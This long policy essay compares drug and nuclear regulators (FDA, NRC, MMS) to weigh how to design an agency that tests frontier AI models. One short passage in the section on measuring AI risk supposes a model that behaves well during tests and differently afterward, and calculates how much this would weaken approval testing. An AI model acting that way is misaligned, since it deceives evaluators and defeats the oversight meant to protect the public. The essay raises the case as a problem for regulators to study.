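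The second pass also helps only if the tests are independent. If both miss the same dangers, the chance of danger could stay near 8.7%. The rule also counts the blame an agency would face rather than the harm a disaster would do. An agency cannot lose more than its whole reputation, so beyond some point a worse disaster does more damage without adding to L. An agency that protects its reputation perfectly may therefore still take too little care over the worst risks.

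A government that chooses a home agency is partly choosing D and L. A trade department hears mostly from people who dislike delay, so its D is probably high. But nobody has measured D or L for any AI agency, so the example doesn't show how large the effect would be.

### When companies choose what to submit

Carpenter's 2004 model leaves out companies' decisions about which products to submit, which depend on how they expect the agency to respond. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007) models these decisions as a game between a company and a regulator. The company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run up to two experiments, which cost money and have public results, and at each stage it can submit the product, test it further, or give up. The regulator wants a higher standard than the company, which might profit from a mediocre product.

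The regulator can deter the worst products but can't reliably screen out those that fall just short. If companies submitted only good products, the regulator would do best to approve everything, and then companies would start submitting bad ones. Some mistakes therefore remain even if everybody behaves rationally. In practice, the FDA rejected 40% to 50% of new drug applications, according to a government estimate cited by Carpenter.

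The regulator's mistakes depend on a company's size and how long it tests its drug. Testing is relatively expensive for a small company, which may be tempted to submit a weak drug early to avoid paying for another trial. The regulator knows this, so it distrusts early submissions from small companies and rejects more of them. It trusts early submissions from large companies more, and so wrongly approves more of their bad drugs. After long testing, the regulator is more suspicious of large companies. A small company that has paid for years of trials probably believes in its drug, so the regulator relaxes and sometimes approves a bad one. A large company can afford to keep testing a mediocre drug, and the regulator wonders why it didn't submit sooner. Wrong rejections therefore fall mostly on small companies after short testing and on large companies after long testing.

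Carpenter and Ting checked the predictions about wrong approvals against FDA records. They measured a company's size by how many drugs it had previously brought to human trials. Since nobody can observe a wrong approval directly, they used two indirect measures. For 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines that government auditors had written about serious changes to the drug's label after approval, and half of the drugs had at least some. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they looked at whether any highly developed country had later withdrawn the drug, and 6.1% had been withdrawn.

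The data fit the prediction about long testing well. Among larger companies with long-tested drugs, one standard deviation more experience went with a withdrawal rate about 9 percentage points lower. The evidence on short testing is much weaker. Most results were in the predicted direction, but the only statistically significant one came from a group of 18 drugs.

Like large drug companies, AI developers can repeat many tests cheaply. If a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of passing a test, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent runs. Carpenter and Ting assumed that the regulator sees every experiment. An AI agency that saw only the successful run would be worse off than any regulator they modeled, so a law that requires developers to report test results should require them to report the failures too.

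### What moved the FDA's reviews

If delay hurts an agency's reputation, the agency should work faster when more people are watching. Carpenter tested this in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) by comparing the FDA's review times for different drugs while accounting for numerous clinical factors. The FDA reviewed a drug faster when the disease it treated got more media coverage and when the richest organization representing patients with that disease had more money. Review times also varied with the number of patient groups, though not linearly. The party and ideology of Congress, its oversight committees and the president made no apparent difference.

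These results fit the reputation theory better than the idea that politicians direct the agency. They don't rule out capture entirely, because drug companies have ties to some patient groups, though Carpenter says the great majority have none. Journalists may also write more about a disease when a promising drug for it is on the way, in which case the drug's promise might explain both the coverage and the speed of the review.

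Staffing also mattered. In a study of 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and colleagues (2003) found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 staff the FDA added. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry. That is mildly encouraging for proposals to have AI companies pay for their own oversight, but the study measured the speed of reviews, and an agency captured by industry can also review applications quickly.

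The most disputed test concerns deadlines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees under a law that came with targets for review times, and by 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine, in *Prescription for Error?* (2008), that the main consequence of missing a deadline was criticism from investors, financial analysts and patient groups.

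Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) asked whether drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline turned out to be less safe. They counted a drug as a problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. They first reported problems with 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, they corrected the figures to 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

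FDA staff rejected the finding. The agency said it could not reproduce the numbers, and Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*). In the corrected figures, only 28% of the drugs were in that group, so the two sides were either using different dates or defining "just before" differently. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too, and he published his raw data.

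The percentages imply only about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 among the rest, so four or five missing warnings are not a trivial error. Even after the correction, though, the rate of problems was about three times as high for drugs approved near the deadline. Woodcock's reply is a reasonable account of what reviewers intend, but pressure can change which drugs they consider ready.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used data from a longer period. It found that decisions piled up before the deadlines and that approvals made just before them again led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues argue that everybody notices a missed deadline at once, whereas a poor decision damages the agency slowly, uncertainly or not at all. The main doubt is that difficult drugs may both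 take longest to review and cause the most trouble afterward, whatever the deadline. The researchers compared similar drugs to address this, but such comparisons can't rule it out. They also accept that deadlines may do more good than harm, since patients get useful drugs sooner.

In the worked example, a model that has passed one test has an 8.7% chance of being dangerous, so the cautious agency would hold it back on Monday. If a deadline on Tuesday raises D, the blame for delay, from 5 to 50, the agency approves the model without having learned anything new. Several of the AI bills set short deadlines, so their sponsors should say what happens if the testers haven't finished. Carpenter advised Congress to pay for enough staff at the FDA and to care about the quality of reviews as well as their speed.

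### Whether AI is ready for an FDA

Carpenter doesn't think that governments can simply copy the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) set out the conditions that approval regulation depends on in medicine and asked whether frontier AI met them. It concluded that frontier AI might not meet them yet but could in the future. Some of the conditions look closer to being met in late 2026 than they did in 2024, but the most important one is still largely unmet.

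The regulator first needs a definite thing to approve. In medicine this is usually a molecule, which stays the same after approval. An AI model can change substantially when it is trained further or connected to new tools, and it is hard to say when it becomes a new model. A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it, because thieves can steal its weights or the developer can use it internally, whereas a failed drug normally sits harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the law helped to define what counts as a new drug, so Congress could do the same for AI. Current bills try to define what counts as a new model, and some cover internal use, but none is yet law, so this condition remains unmet.

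The regulator also has to know who the producers are and notice when they make something new. This is easier for the most capable models because only a few well-known companies build them. Carpenter and Ezell add that training such a model takes so much computing power that data center owners could detect it. Better algorithms weaken this check, however, just as they weaken the computing thresholds in the bills. Far more companies build products on top of these models, and they know less about the models' flaws. The condition therefore holds for the largest developers but not for everyone who can change a model's behavior.

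AI differs most from medicine in how well its risks can be measured. Drug reviewers know that many drugs harm the liver and how to measure the damage, and their trials have enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign such probabilities to the harms of frontier AI, or even list all the harms. Testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators did the same before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also have learned to behave well during tests and differently afterward.

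Suppose that such a model fools the test in the worked example, so that dangerous models pass 60% of the time instead of 20%. The cautious agency would then need six passes in a row before approving a model, and only 53% of safe models would pass all six. Nobody knows the right percentage for most tests of frontier models. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in September 2026 give researchers real events to study, and mandatory incident reports would add more. But a few dozen incidents involving different models are much weaker evidence than a trial with thousands of patients. This condition is unmet, and no choice of home agency seems likely to fix that quickly, though an agency with good measurement scientists would have the best chance.

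A good test is of little use if the regulator can't tell whether the company carried it out properly. The FDA struggles with this after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs it approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Regulators watch banks much more closely, and American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI companies have let outsiders test some models and promised outside auditors in their September accord, but they can drop these voluntary commitments. The resident evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft would come close to meeting this condition, which for now is met only as far as the companies allow.

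Finally, the regulator has to be able to stop a company that ignores it. Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles, along with the difficulty of measuring risk. The United States has since shown, with its export controls on Anthropic's models, that it can stop a domestic developer, but it cannot stop a laboratory in China that publishes its weights for anyone to download. Medicine also has doctors, pharmacists and insurers who keep unapproved drugs out of ordinary use, and AI has few equivalents. Companies might move to countries with weaker rules, though the history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring. European regulators were once more lenient than the FDA, but they moved toward its standards rather than the FDA lowering its own.

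Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments start with lighter rules and learn from them. American drug regulation began that way in 1906, when officials could inspect medicines and remove them from sale but could not stop new ones from being sold. They gained that power in 1938, and a requirement to prove that drugs work followed in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had improved. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this approach has a serious weakness for AI, because the worst harms might come before regulators have learned enough to prevent them. The United States has taken the steps in the opposite order with its export controls, and officials are already blocking models without a reliable way to measure how dangerous they are.

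## Whether independence or a single mission makes a regulator perform better

Lawmakers who worry about the pressures on a regulator usually either make it independent, so that a president or cabinet secretary can't easily overrule or dismiss its leaders, or remove any duty to promote the industry it polices. Either change should make officials less afraid of being blamed for delay. Both ideas are so familiar that people seldom ask for evidence, and much of the evidence that exists comes from work only distantly related to testing dangerous products.

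### Forecasts from political and insulated agencies

Carrigan and Poole (2015) point out in *Structuring Regulators* that independence is a matter of degree. Regulators also have no common measure of performance, unlike economic forecasters, whose forecasts anyone can later compare with what happened.

In 2005 the political scientists George Krause and James Douglas compared the accuracy of economic and budget forecasts by US agencies with different legal structures. These included the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's own office, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress. If insulation from the president improves an agency's work, the OMB's forecasts should be less accurate. Krause and Douglas found no consistent advantage for the more insulated agencies. They argued that agencies of every structure have a reputation for competence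 to protect.

Competition from a rival agency didn't help much either. Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 partly because it distrusted the president's numbers. Krause and Douglas (2006), in *Does agency competition improve the quality of policy analysis?*, found that budget projections from the president's Office of Management and Budget often got worse after the CBO was created. The two agencies shared information and produced work of about the same quality.

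Even the Federal Reserve, one of the most independent American agencies, has made forecasting errors that varied with the president's party. In *Inflated Expectations*, Gandrud and Grafström (2014) found that its staff predicted too much inflation under Democratic presidents and too little under Republicans, whatever policies those presidents followed. These errors did not require pressure from a president. The staff seem to have relied on a rule of thumb about what each party does in office.

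An agency's stability may matter more than its legal status. In *Explaining Bureaucratic Optimism*, Krause and Corder (2007) compared long-range economic forecasts from the OMB and the Social Security Administration between 1979 and 2003 and found that the OMB's were more optimistic. Both agencies are in the executive branch, but the OMB is less stable. An optimistic forecast pleases the president now, while the embarrassment of being wrong comes years later. Krause and Corder argue that an unstable agency gives that embarrassment less weight.

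The most detailed study, *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (Krause, Lewis and Douglas 2006), examined how the staffing of forecasting agencies related to the accuracy of revenue forecasts in the 50 American states from 1987 to 2002. In some states elected politicians chose the agency's head, and in others an unelected official did. The staff were either civil servants hired on merit or people whom their superiors could hire and fire at will. States that mixed the two systems generally forecast best. Heads chosen by politicians did better with merit-selected staff, while heads chosen by an unelected official did better with at-will staff.

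Krause and colleagues explain this by what each group knows and overlooks. Political appointees bring outside information and question old habits, but they can be shortsighted when an election is near. Career staff have expertise and long memories, but an agency made up entirely of insulated people can miss information held elsewhere in government. This does not justify filling an agency with appointees, and Krause and colleagues cite research showing that federal programs run by career managers got better management grades than those run by appointees.

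Forecasting, like safety regulation, requires technical judgment under uncertainty, and in both a president may prefer an optimistic answer. But a state learns within about a year whether its revenue forecast was right, whereas a regulator may never learn that it wrongly held back a safe product, and may learn about a dangerous one only from a disaster. Forecasters also don't depend on a few rich companies for their data, and nobody sues them over pessimistic forecasts. These studies weaken the claim that independence makes experts more accurate, but they didn't test whether it protects against industry pressure, so they give little reason to think it is useless for that purpose.

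The OMB's optimism showed in its long-range forecasts, and judging the danger of an AI model is closer to those because feedback comes late, if at all. CAISSI has been renamed twice and might soon move or merge, so on Krause and Corder's theory it should be tempted to please people now. Many of the AI bills would put a political appointee above technical staff. This is similar to one of the better arrangements in the state study, provided that civil service rules protect the staff in practice.

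### Regulators with a second job

Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) tested the other claim, that a regulator does worse if it also has a non-regulatory mission. His 2012 Harvard dissertation of the same title, which Carpenter supervised, classified 144 federal agencies by the programs they ran. It counted an agency as combined if it had at least one regulatory program and at least one program of another kind, such as making grants, lending money or doing research.

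To measure performance, Carrigan used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the OMB ran under President George W. Bush from 2002 to 2008. OMB examiners and the agencies together graded nearly every federal program. Carrigan used only the part of the grade for whether a program had achieved its goals, then averaged the scores within each agency, weighting them by program funding. The dissertation covers 1,062 programs. Carrigan also used a survey that asked federal employees whether they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

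| Kind of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Combines regulation with something else | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

Combined agencies scored about nine points lower than all the others together. If the two groups really performed equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about nine and a half points when Carrigan accounted for funding and political leaning, and when he compared agencies within the same department.

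In Carrigan's results, agencies that combined regulation with other work did both about equally badly, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on the rest. This doesn't fit the usual explanation that a regulator with a second job neglects regulation. Doing several things at once doesn't fully explain the low scores either, because most other combinations of programs had no clear effect.

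The comparison of scores has three weaknesses. Agencies that experts rated as more conservative scored higher, with a difference of about 11 points between a fairly liberal department such as Labor and a more conservative one such as Interior. That difference is larger than the apparent effect of combining functions, though Carrigan adjusted for ideology. The scores also measure progress toward goals that the agencies helped to set, and a safety regulator can meet its annual goals while overlooking the risk of an accident that would ruin it. Finally, only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so the main comparison is mostly between combined regulators and agencies that don't regulate at all.

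A bigger problem for the AI debate is that "combined" covers much more than promoting an industry. It includes regulators that also run a research program, even if the companies they regulate dislike the research. A more relevant follow-up article by Carrigan, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the same people or firms. An office would face this conflict if it helped a developer sell a model abroad while threatening to block the same model.

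Carrigan gives two reasons why combined agencies struggle. The first is that staff who don't know which goal comes first may waste effort, argue over priorities, or settle on one goal and neglect the other. The survey supports this, since fewer people in combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals. But combined agencies still did worse when Carrigan compared agencies with similar survey answers, so confusion about priorities explains only part of the gap.

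The second reason is that tasks can depend on each other even when their goals conflict. Defenders of the Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks argue that examining banks gives the Fed information it needs to set interest rates and lend in a crisis, even though it may be tempted to hide bank failures that its own policies caused. An agency can reduce such conflict by separating the groups that do these tasks, but then they find it harder to work together. Carrigan's formal model suggests that some loss is hard to avoid whether the groups are separated or combined, even if every official is loyal and competent.

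Separating the functions into two agencies may therefore be worse than leaving them in one that performs poorly, depending on how much the work on one function teaches staff about the other. Engineers who test AI models learn what a useful safety standard would require, and a government that put testing and standards in different agencies would lose some of the benefit of that knowledge. Those engineers would probably gain little from working with colleagues who promote exports.

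### The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed nuclear plants. During the 1960s and early 1970s, as Carrigan recounts, critics increasingly charged that its safety programs weren't rigorous enough to prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. Congress split the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the development of nuclear power to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The latter became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. That department, which Hawley and Blumenthal want to test AI models, is therefore partly descended from the AEC's promotional side.

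Congress had changed the regulator's legal duties, but the NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979 that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. The commission found the agency so preoccupied with licensing plants that it gave too little attention to whether they ran safely, and concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes.

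Kemeny's commission also thought that the NRC had the wrong kind of independence. Five commissioners ran the agency, and nobody was clearly in charge. The commission recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. The best-known review of an independent safety regulator therefore recommended less independence from the White House, which suggests that such independence does not always improve safety. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave the chair more power in 1980.

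The NRC's separation from promotion has weakened in recent years. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for sweeping changes to the NRC's rules and an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. The following month he fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order tells the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, which resembles the AEC's former role.

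The NRC's legal independence has also become less secure. In late June 2026 the Supreme Court gave the president new power over independent agencies, which critics said he could use against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Earlier that month the agency's chair, Ho Nieh, had defended its autonomy while arguing that soaring demand for power required regulators to license reactors faster. His statement that "Independence does not mean isolation" is the title of the article in which Acharya (2026) reported his remarks.

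In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to Nieh that counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision at the NRC. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. The letter supported more efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of the changes on safety. It also asked for all the formal objections that staff had filed. In July, Democrats had criticized a bill to scale down a committee that independently reviews new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

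Nobody can yet say whether these reforms have made reactors more dangerous. The burdens of some of the old rules may well have outweighed their benefits, and faster decisions aren't necessarily careless. But the episode shows how much a president and Congress can change an independent agency without abolishing it. An AI board that Congress created now would start with less legal protection than the NRC had in 1975.

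### The breakup of the Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig started an oil spill that released roughly 4.9 million barrels into the Gulf of Mexico. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of about 1,600 people in the Department of the Interior. It sold companies the right to drill offshore, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced the safety rules. Strict enforcement could slow production and reduce revenue, some of which the agency could use to cover its own budget.

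Critics could also cite investigators' findings that staff in one of the agency's revenue programs accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies between 2002 and 2006, and that two of them had brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. Inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had taken gifts from people at the companies they inspected and gone hunting and fishing with them. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and that some had known the company people all their lives.

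Carrigan accepts that regulation was lax but doubts that collecting revenue caused it. The MMS was created because an earlier separation of duties had failed. Before 1982, the US Geological Survey had neglected revenue collection and coordinated badly with the Bureau of Land Management, which shared responsibility for offshore drilling. Interior Secretary James Watt therefore brought the work together in the MMS. Its revenue and offshore staff belonged to separate divisions and worked mainly in different states. Carrigan reviewed congressional hearings and budgets from the agency's creation to 2009 and found little sign that revenue work had crowded out safety.

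The MMS did, however, put leasing and safety in the same offshore division. Combining them made sense because people who decide where companies may drill need to know which sites are hazardous, but it also made it easy to favor drilling. Carrigan argues that politicians and the public pushed the agency in that direction. The internal conflict made the agency easier to push, but a regulator with only one mission would have faced the same demand for oil. This seems right but incomplete, because an agency whose own staff sell the leases has less reason to resist that pressure.

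Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced the breakup on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking. Revenue collection moved to a new office that October. A year later the department divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which enforces safety rules. The safety bureau took over the MMS's inspectors and regional offices. Both bureaus stayed in Interior and reported to the same assistant secretary.

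The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the safety bureau in 2016. It found that the bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster and had made limited progress in fixing long-standing weaknesses in enforcement. The bureau issued stricter rules on controlling wells that year, but relaxed some of them in 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling. The bureau had no leases to sell, so its own mission can't explain the change, which lends some support to Carrigan's emphasis on politics.

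### Why the evidence can't settle the matter

Governments may choose an agency's legal structure for reasons that also affect its performance. Carrigan mentions the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that politicians sometimes design clumsy agencies on purpose, because a slow agency is easier to control. They may also combine functions where the work is unusually complicated. In either case, combined agencies could perform worse because of problems that splitting them would not fix. Carrigan also points to a bias in the other direction. If governments break up the worst combined agencies, those that remain will look better than combined agencies generally are.

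Before-and-after comparisons have a different weakness, because splits tend to follow disasters or years of complaint. An agency will probably do better after its worst year, whether or not anyone reorganizes it. Disasters also lead to new rules and more inspectors, and they frighten executives. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own organization to inspect plants and compare their safety, so later improvements can't all be credited to the NRC, let alone to the 1974 split. Serious accidents are also so rare that even a bad regulator can go twenty years without one.

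People also remember failed combined regulators far better than ones that worked quietly for decades. Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, belonged to the trade ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and the government moved oversight to the environment ministry after the Fukushima meltdown in 2011. Anyone who objects to putting AI oversight in the Department of Commerce will probably find this case persuasive. Carrigan wanted data on 144 agencies so that memorable failures like this one wouldn't distort the picture.

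The evidence supports removing an agency's duty to promote its industry, as Congress did with the FAA, more than it supports making the agency independent. A broad but rough statistical pattern and a plausible mechanism support the case against conflicting duties, while the case for independence rests largely on forecasting studies that mostly failed to find its benefits. In both histories the new agency kept its predecessor's staff and many of its habits, so Congress would probably get more from a split if it came with new hiring, training and inspection methods.

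Congress could also make the next reorganization easier to judge. It could have outside experts plant known flaws in test models and record how many an AI agency's evaluators found, starting before any reorganization and continuing afterward. The flaws would have to be new each time, or the evaluators would learn the answers.

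## How the FDA built its reputation and where it has lost it

The FDA has never had the legal independence that lawmakers often want for a regulator. It has always been part of a larger department or agency, and the president can dismiss its head. Even so, it became the drug regulator that other countries imitated. It owes much of that reputation to two disasters, one in 1937 and one around 1960, and to how its staff handled them. Its later troubles came mostly from pressure to work faster.

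### The elixir and the law of 1938

In the 1930s a company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. FDA officials wanted a stronger law, so they put together an exhibit of dangerous but legal products, which a reporter called "The American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's history of the period, the bill they wanted sat in Congress for five years.

In 1937 the chief chemist of the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, then shipped it all over the country. The mixture killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995),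 and many of them were children with sore throats.

The American Medical Association (AMA) heard of the deaths first, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA learned of them three days after the AMA, from a doctor in New York. By then the company had asked more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, without telling them that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a stronger warning and put nearly all of its own 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. A doctor in South Carolina told one inspector that none of his patients had died. The inspector later found a bottle with the doctor's label on a mill worker's grave, and learned that four of the doctor's patients had died. Officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made.

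The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. If Massengill had called it a solution, selling it would have been legal. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, publicly complained that he had to rely on a "technical and trivial" charge and warned that such deaths would continue until Congress passed an adequate law.

The search strengthened the agency's performative reputation, because its staff had found the bottles, and its moral reputation, because they had tried to protect people while the manufacturer denied any responsibility. The public and Congress were the audiences that mattered. Scientists had less reason to be impressed, since the AMA had done the chemistry. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, and from then on companies had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before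 they sold it.

Ballentine worked in the FDA's public affairs office, so her account flatters the agency. But even she writes that legislators had settled most of their arguments before anyone died. The disaster sped up a bill that was nearly ready and led to an added section on new drugs. Without a bill already in Congress, Campbell's agency might have gained little more than sympathy.

### Frances Kelsey and the law of 1962

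A weakness of the 1938 law was that an application to sell a drug took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, under the name Kevadon. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired doctor and pharmacologist. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 countries in Europe and Africa had already approved the drug. Kelsey had been a student in the University of Chicago laboratory that tested the elixir on animals in 1937, and she was not inclined to take a company's word on safety. She repeatedly called the application incomplete and asked for better data, which restarted the review period each time, while the company complained to her superiors. When she read in a British medical journal that some users had nerve damage, she also asked whether the drug could harm a fetus.

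Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide because she thought the company had failed to show it was safe. She didn't yet know that it caused birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had discovered the defects, so the FDA never formally refused it. The drug caused deformities in more than 10,000 babies in 46 countries. The United States had about 17 cases, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, some of them caused by samples the company had given to doctors as an experimental drug.

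Senator Estes Kefauver had by then been holding hearings on the drug industry for more than two years, originally about prices and marketing. His bill was in trouble until a newspaper published Kelsey's story in July 1962. President John F. Kennedy signed a version of it on 10 October and handed Kelsey one of the pens, as a photograph in University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* shows. He had already given her the highest civilian award for federal employees. The new law required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

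Congress didn't need most of the 1962 drug amendments to stop another thalidomide, because existing law had already kept the drug off the US market. The episode showed that the FDA could be trusted with a veto, and Congress responded by expanding that veto to cover whether drugs work. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, earned the agency a moral reputation with the public and a technical one with scientists and foreign governments, and both were useful well beyond this case. In 1963, Britain, which had allowed thalidomide, set up its own committee to review new drugs.

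### Turning good judgment into routine

An agency can't rely on having someone like Kelsey review every application. The FDA's doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians built procedures that made her kind of doubt normal. Rules from 1963 divided human trials into three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they can tolerate. In the second, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to look for signs that it works. In the third, they compare it with a placebo or another treatment in a much larger group. Each phase exposes more people only after the previous one has given some reason to think it is safe.

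When a company applies for approval, reviewers from different disciplines examine its data and write separate assessments. This review process depends heavily on the agency's organizational identity. Reviewers regard finding a flaw in a trial as good work, even if it delays a popular drug. The FDA also developed standing committees of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote. The votes don't bind the agency, but they let other scientists see whether it is listening to the experts, which helps both its procedural and technical reputations.

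The FDA applied the 1962 standard to old drugs too. With panels from the National Academy of Sciences, it reviewed more than 3,000 products that had entered the market since 1938, and by 1984 it had found that about a thousand lacked evidence that they worked. One was Panalba, a popular combination of antibiotics. Its maker, Upjohn, pointed to the many doctors who prescribed it, but in 1970 a federal appeals court agreed with the FDA that doctors' experience was no substitute for controlled trials. Companies learned to design their research around what the agency would accept. Ramachandran (2025) told a Senate committee that this influence on the kinds of drugs companies develop matters more than the FDA's role in giving patients access to them.

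### Activists and user fees

By the 1980s the agency had little money, and a drug review took two to three years on average, longer than people with AIDS could wait. On 11 October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland and accused it of letting patients die. The agency had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in 1987 after a review of less than four months. But the protesters had a strong moral argument, because a trial that protects future patients can deny current patients their only chance. They also learned enough pharmacology to argue with the agency's scientists about trial design, which made them hard to dismiss.

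The FDA responded by giving some patients access to drugs still in trials. In 1992 it also created accelerated approval for serious diseases. A company could get approval by showing that its drug affected a substitute measure, such as a blood count, that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It then had to confirm the benefit in a later study. The agency thus accepted less certainty before approval in return for later evidence, which companies have often been slow to provide. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of required follow-up studies behind schedule.

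Congress addressed the staff shortage that same year with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which introduced the company fees and review deadlines that Carpenter later studied. The standard deadline was initially 12 months. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* cites research by Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who found that review times fell from more than three years in 1983 to less than one year in 2017. Part of that drop came before the fees were introduced.

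A company pays the fees whether or not the FDA approves its product, so the fees don't buy approval. They do give the industry a say in how the agency works. Every five years the FDA negotiates with companies over what the money is for, then reports to them on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, considers this a serious weakness and cites a 2022 estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. (The share is lower for the whole agency, which also regulates food.) The institute adds that the FDA meets with the industry much more often than with the public. This helps explain why the agency watches its deadlines so closely, though it doesn't prove capture. That focus on deadlines may do harm. Carpenter found that drugs approved just before a deadline caused more problems, though the finding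 is disputed.

### Vioxx and Aduhelm

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller from the drug company Merck, in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. A trial in 2000 found that patients taking Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller. Merck suggested that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA could not order Merck to change the label, so the two sides negotiated over a warning until April 2002. About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004, when another trial confirmed the danger.

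That November David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. His superiors disputed his work. Graham's most damaging charge was that the office that had approved a drug also decided what to do when evidence of harm appeared. Its staff would have to admit a mistake in order to correct it. Reputation theory predicts that officials whose standing rests on good judgment will be reluctant to do that, and this reluctance is a much more plausible explanation for the delay than bribery or laziness.

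In 2007, after Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes. Congress had expanded the agency's authority after the 1937 disaster too, but this time the agency's reputation suffered. Officials could blame a weak law for nearly everything that went wrong in 1937, but for only part of the delay over Vioxx. One of the FDA's own scientists blamed the agency for the rest.

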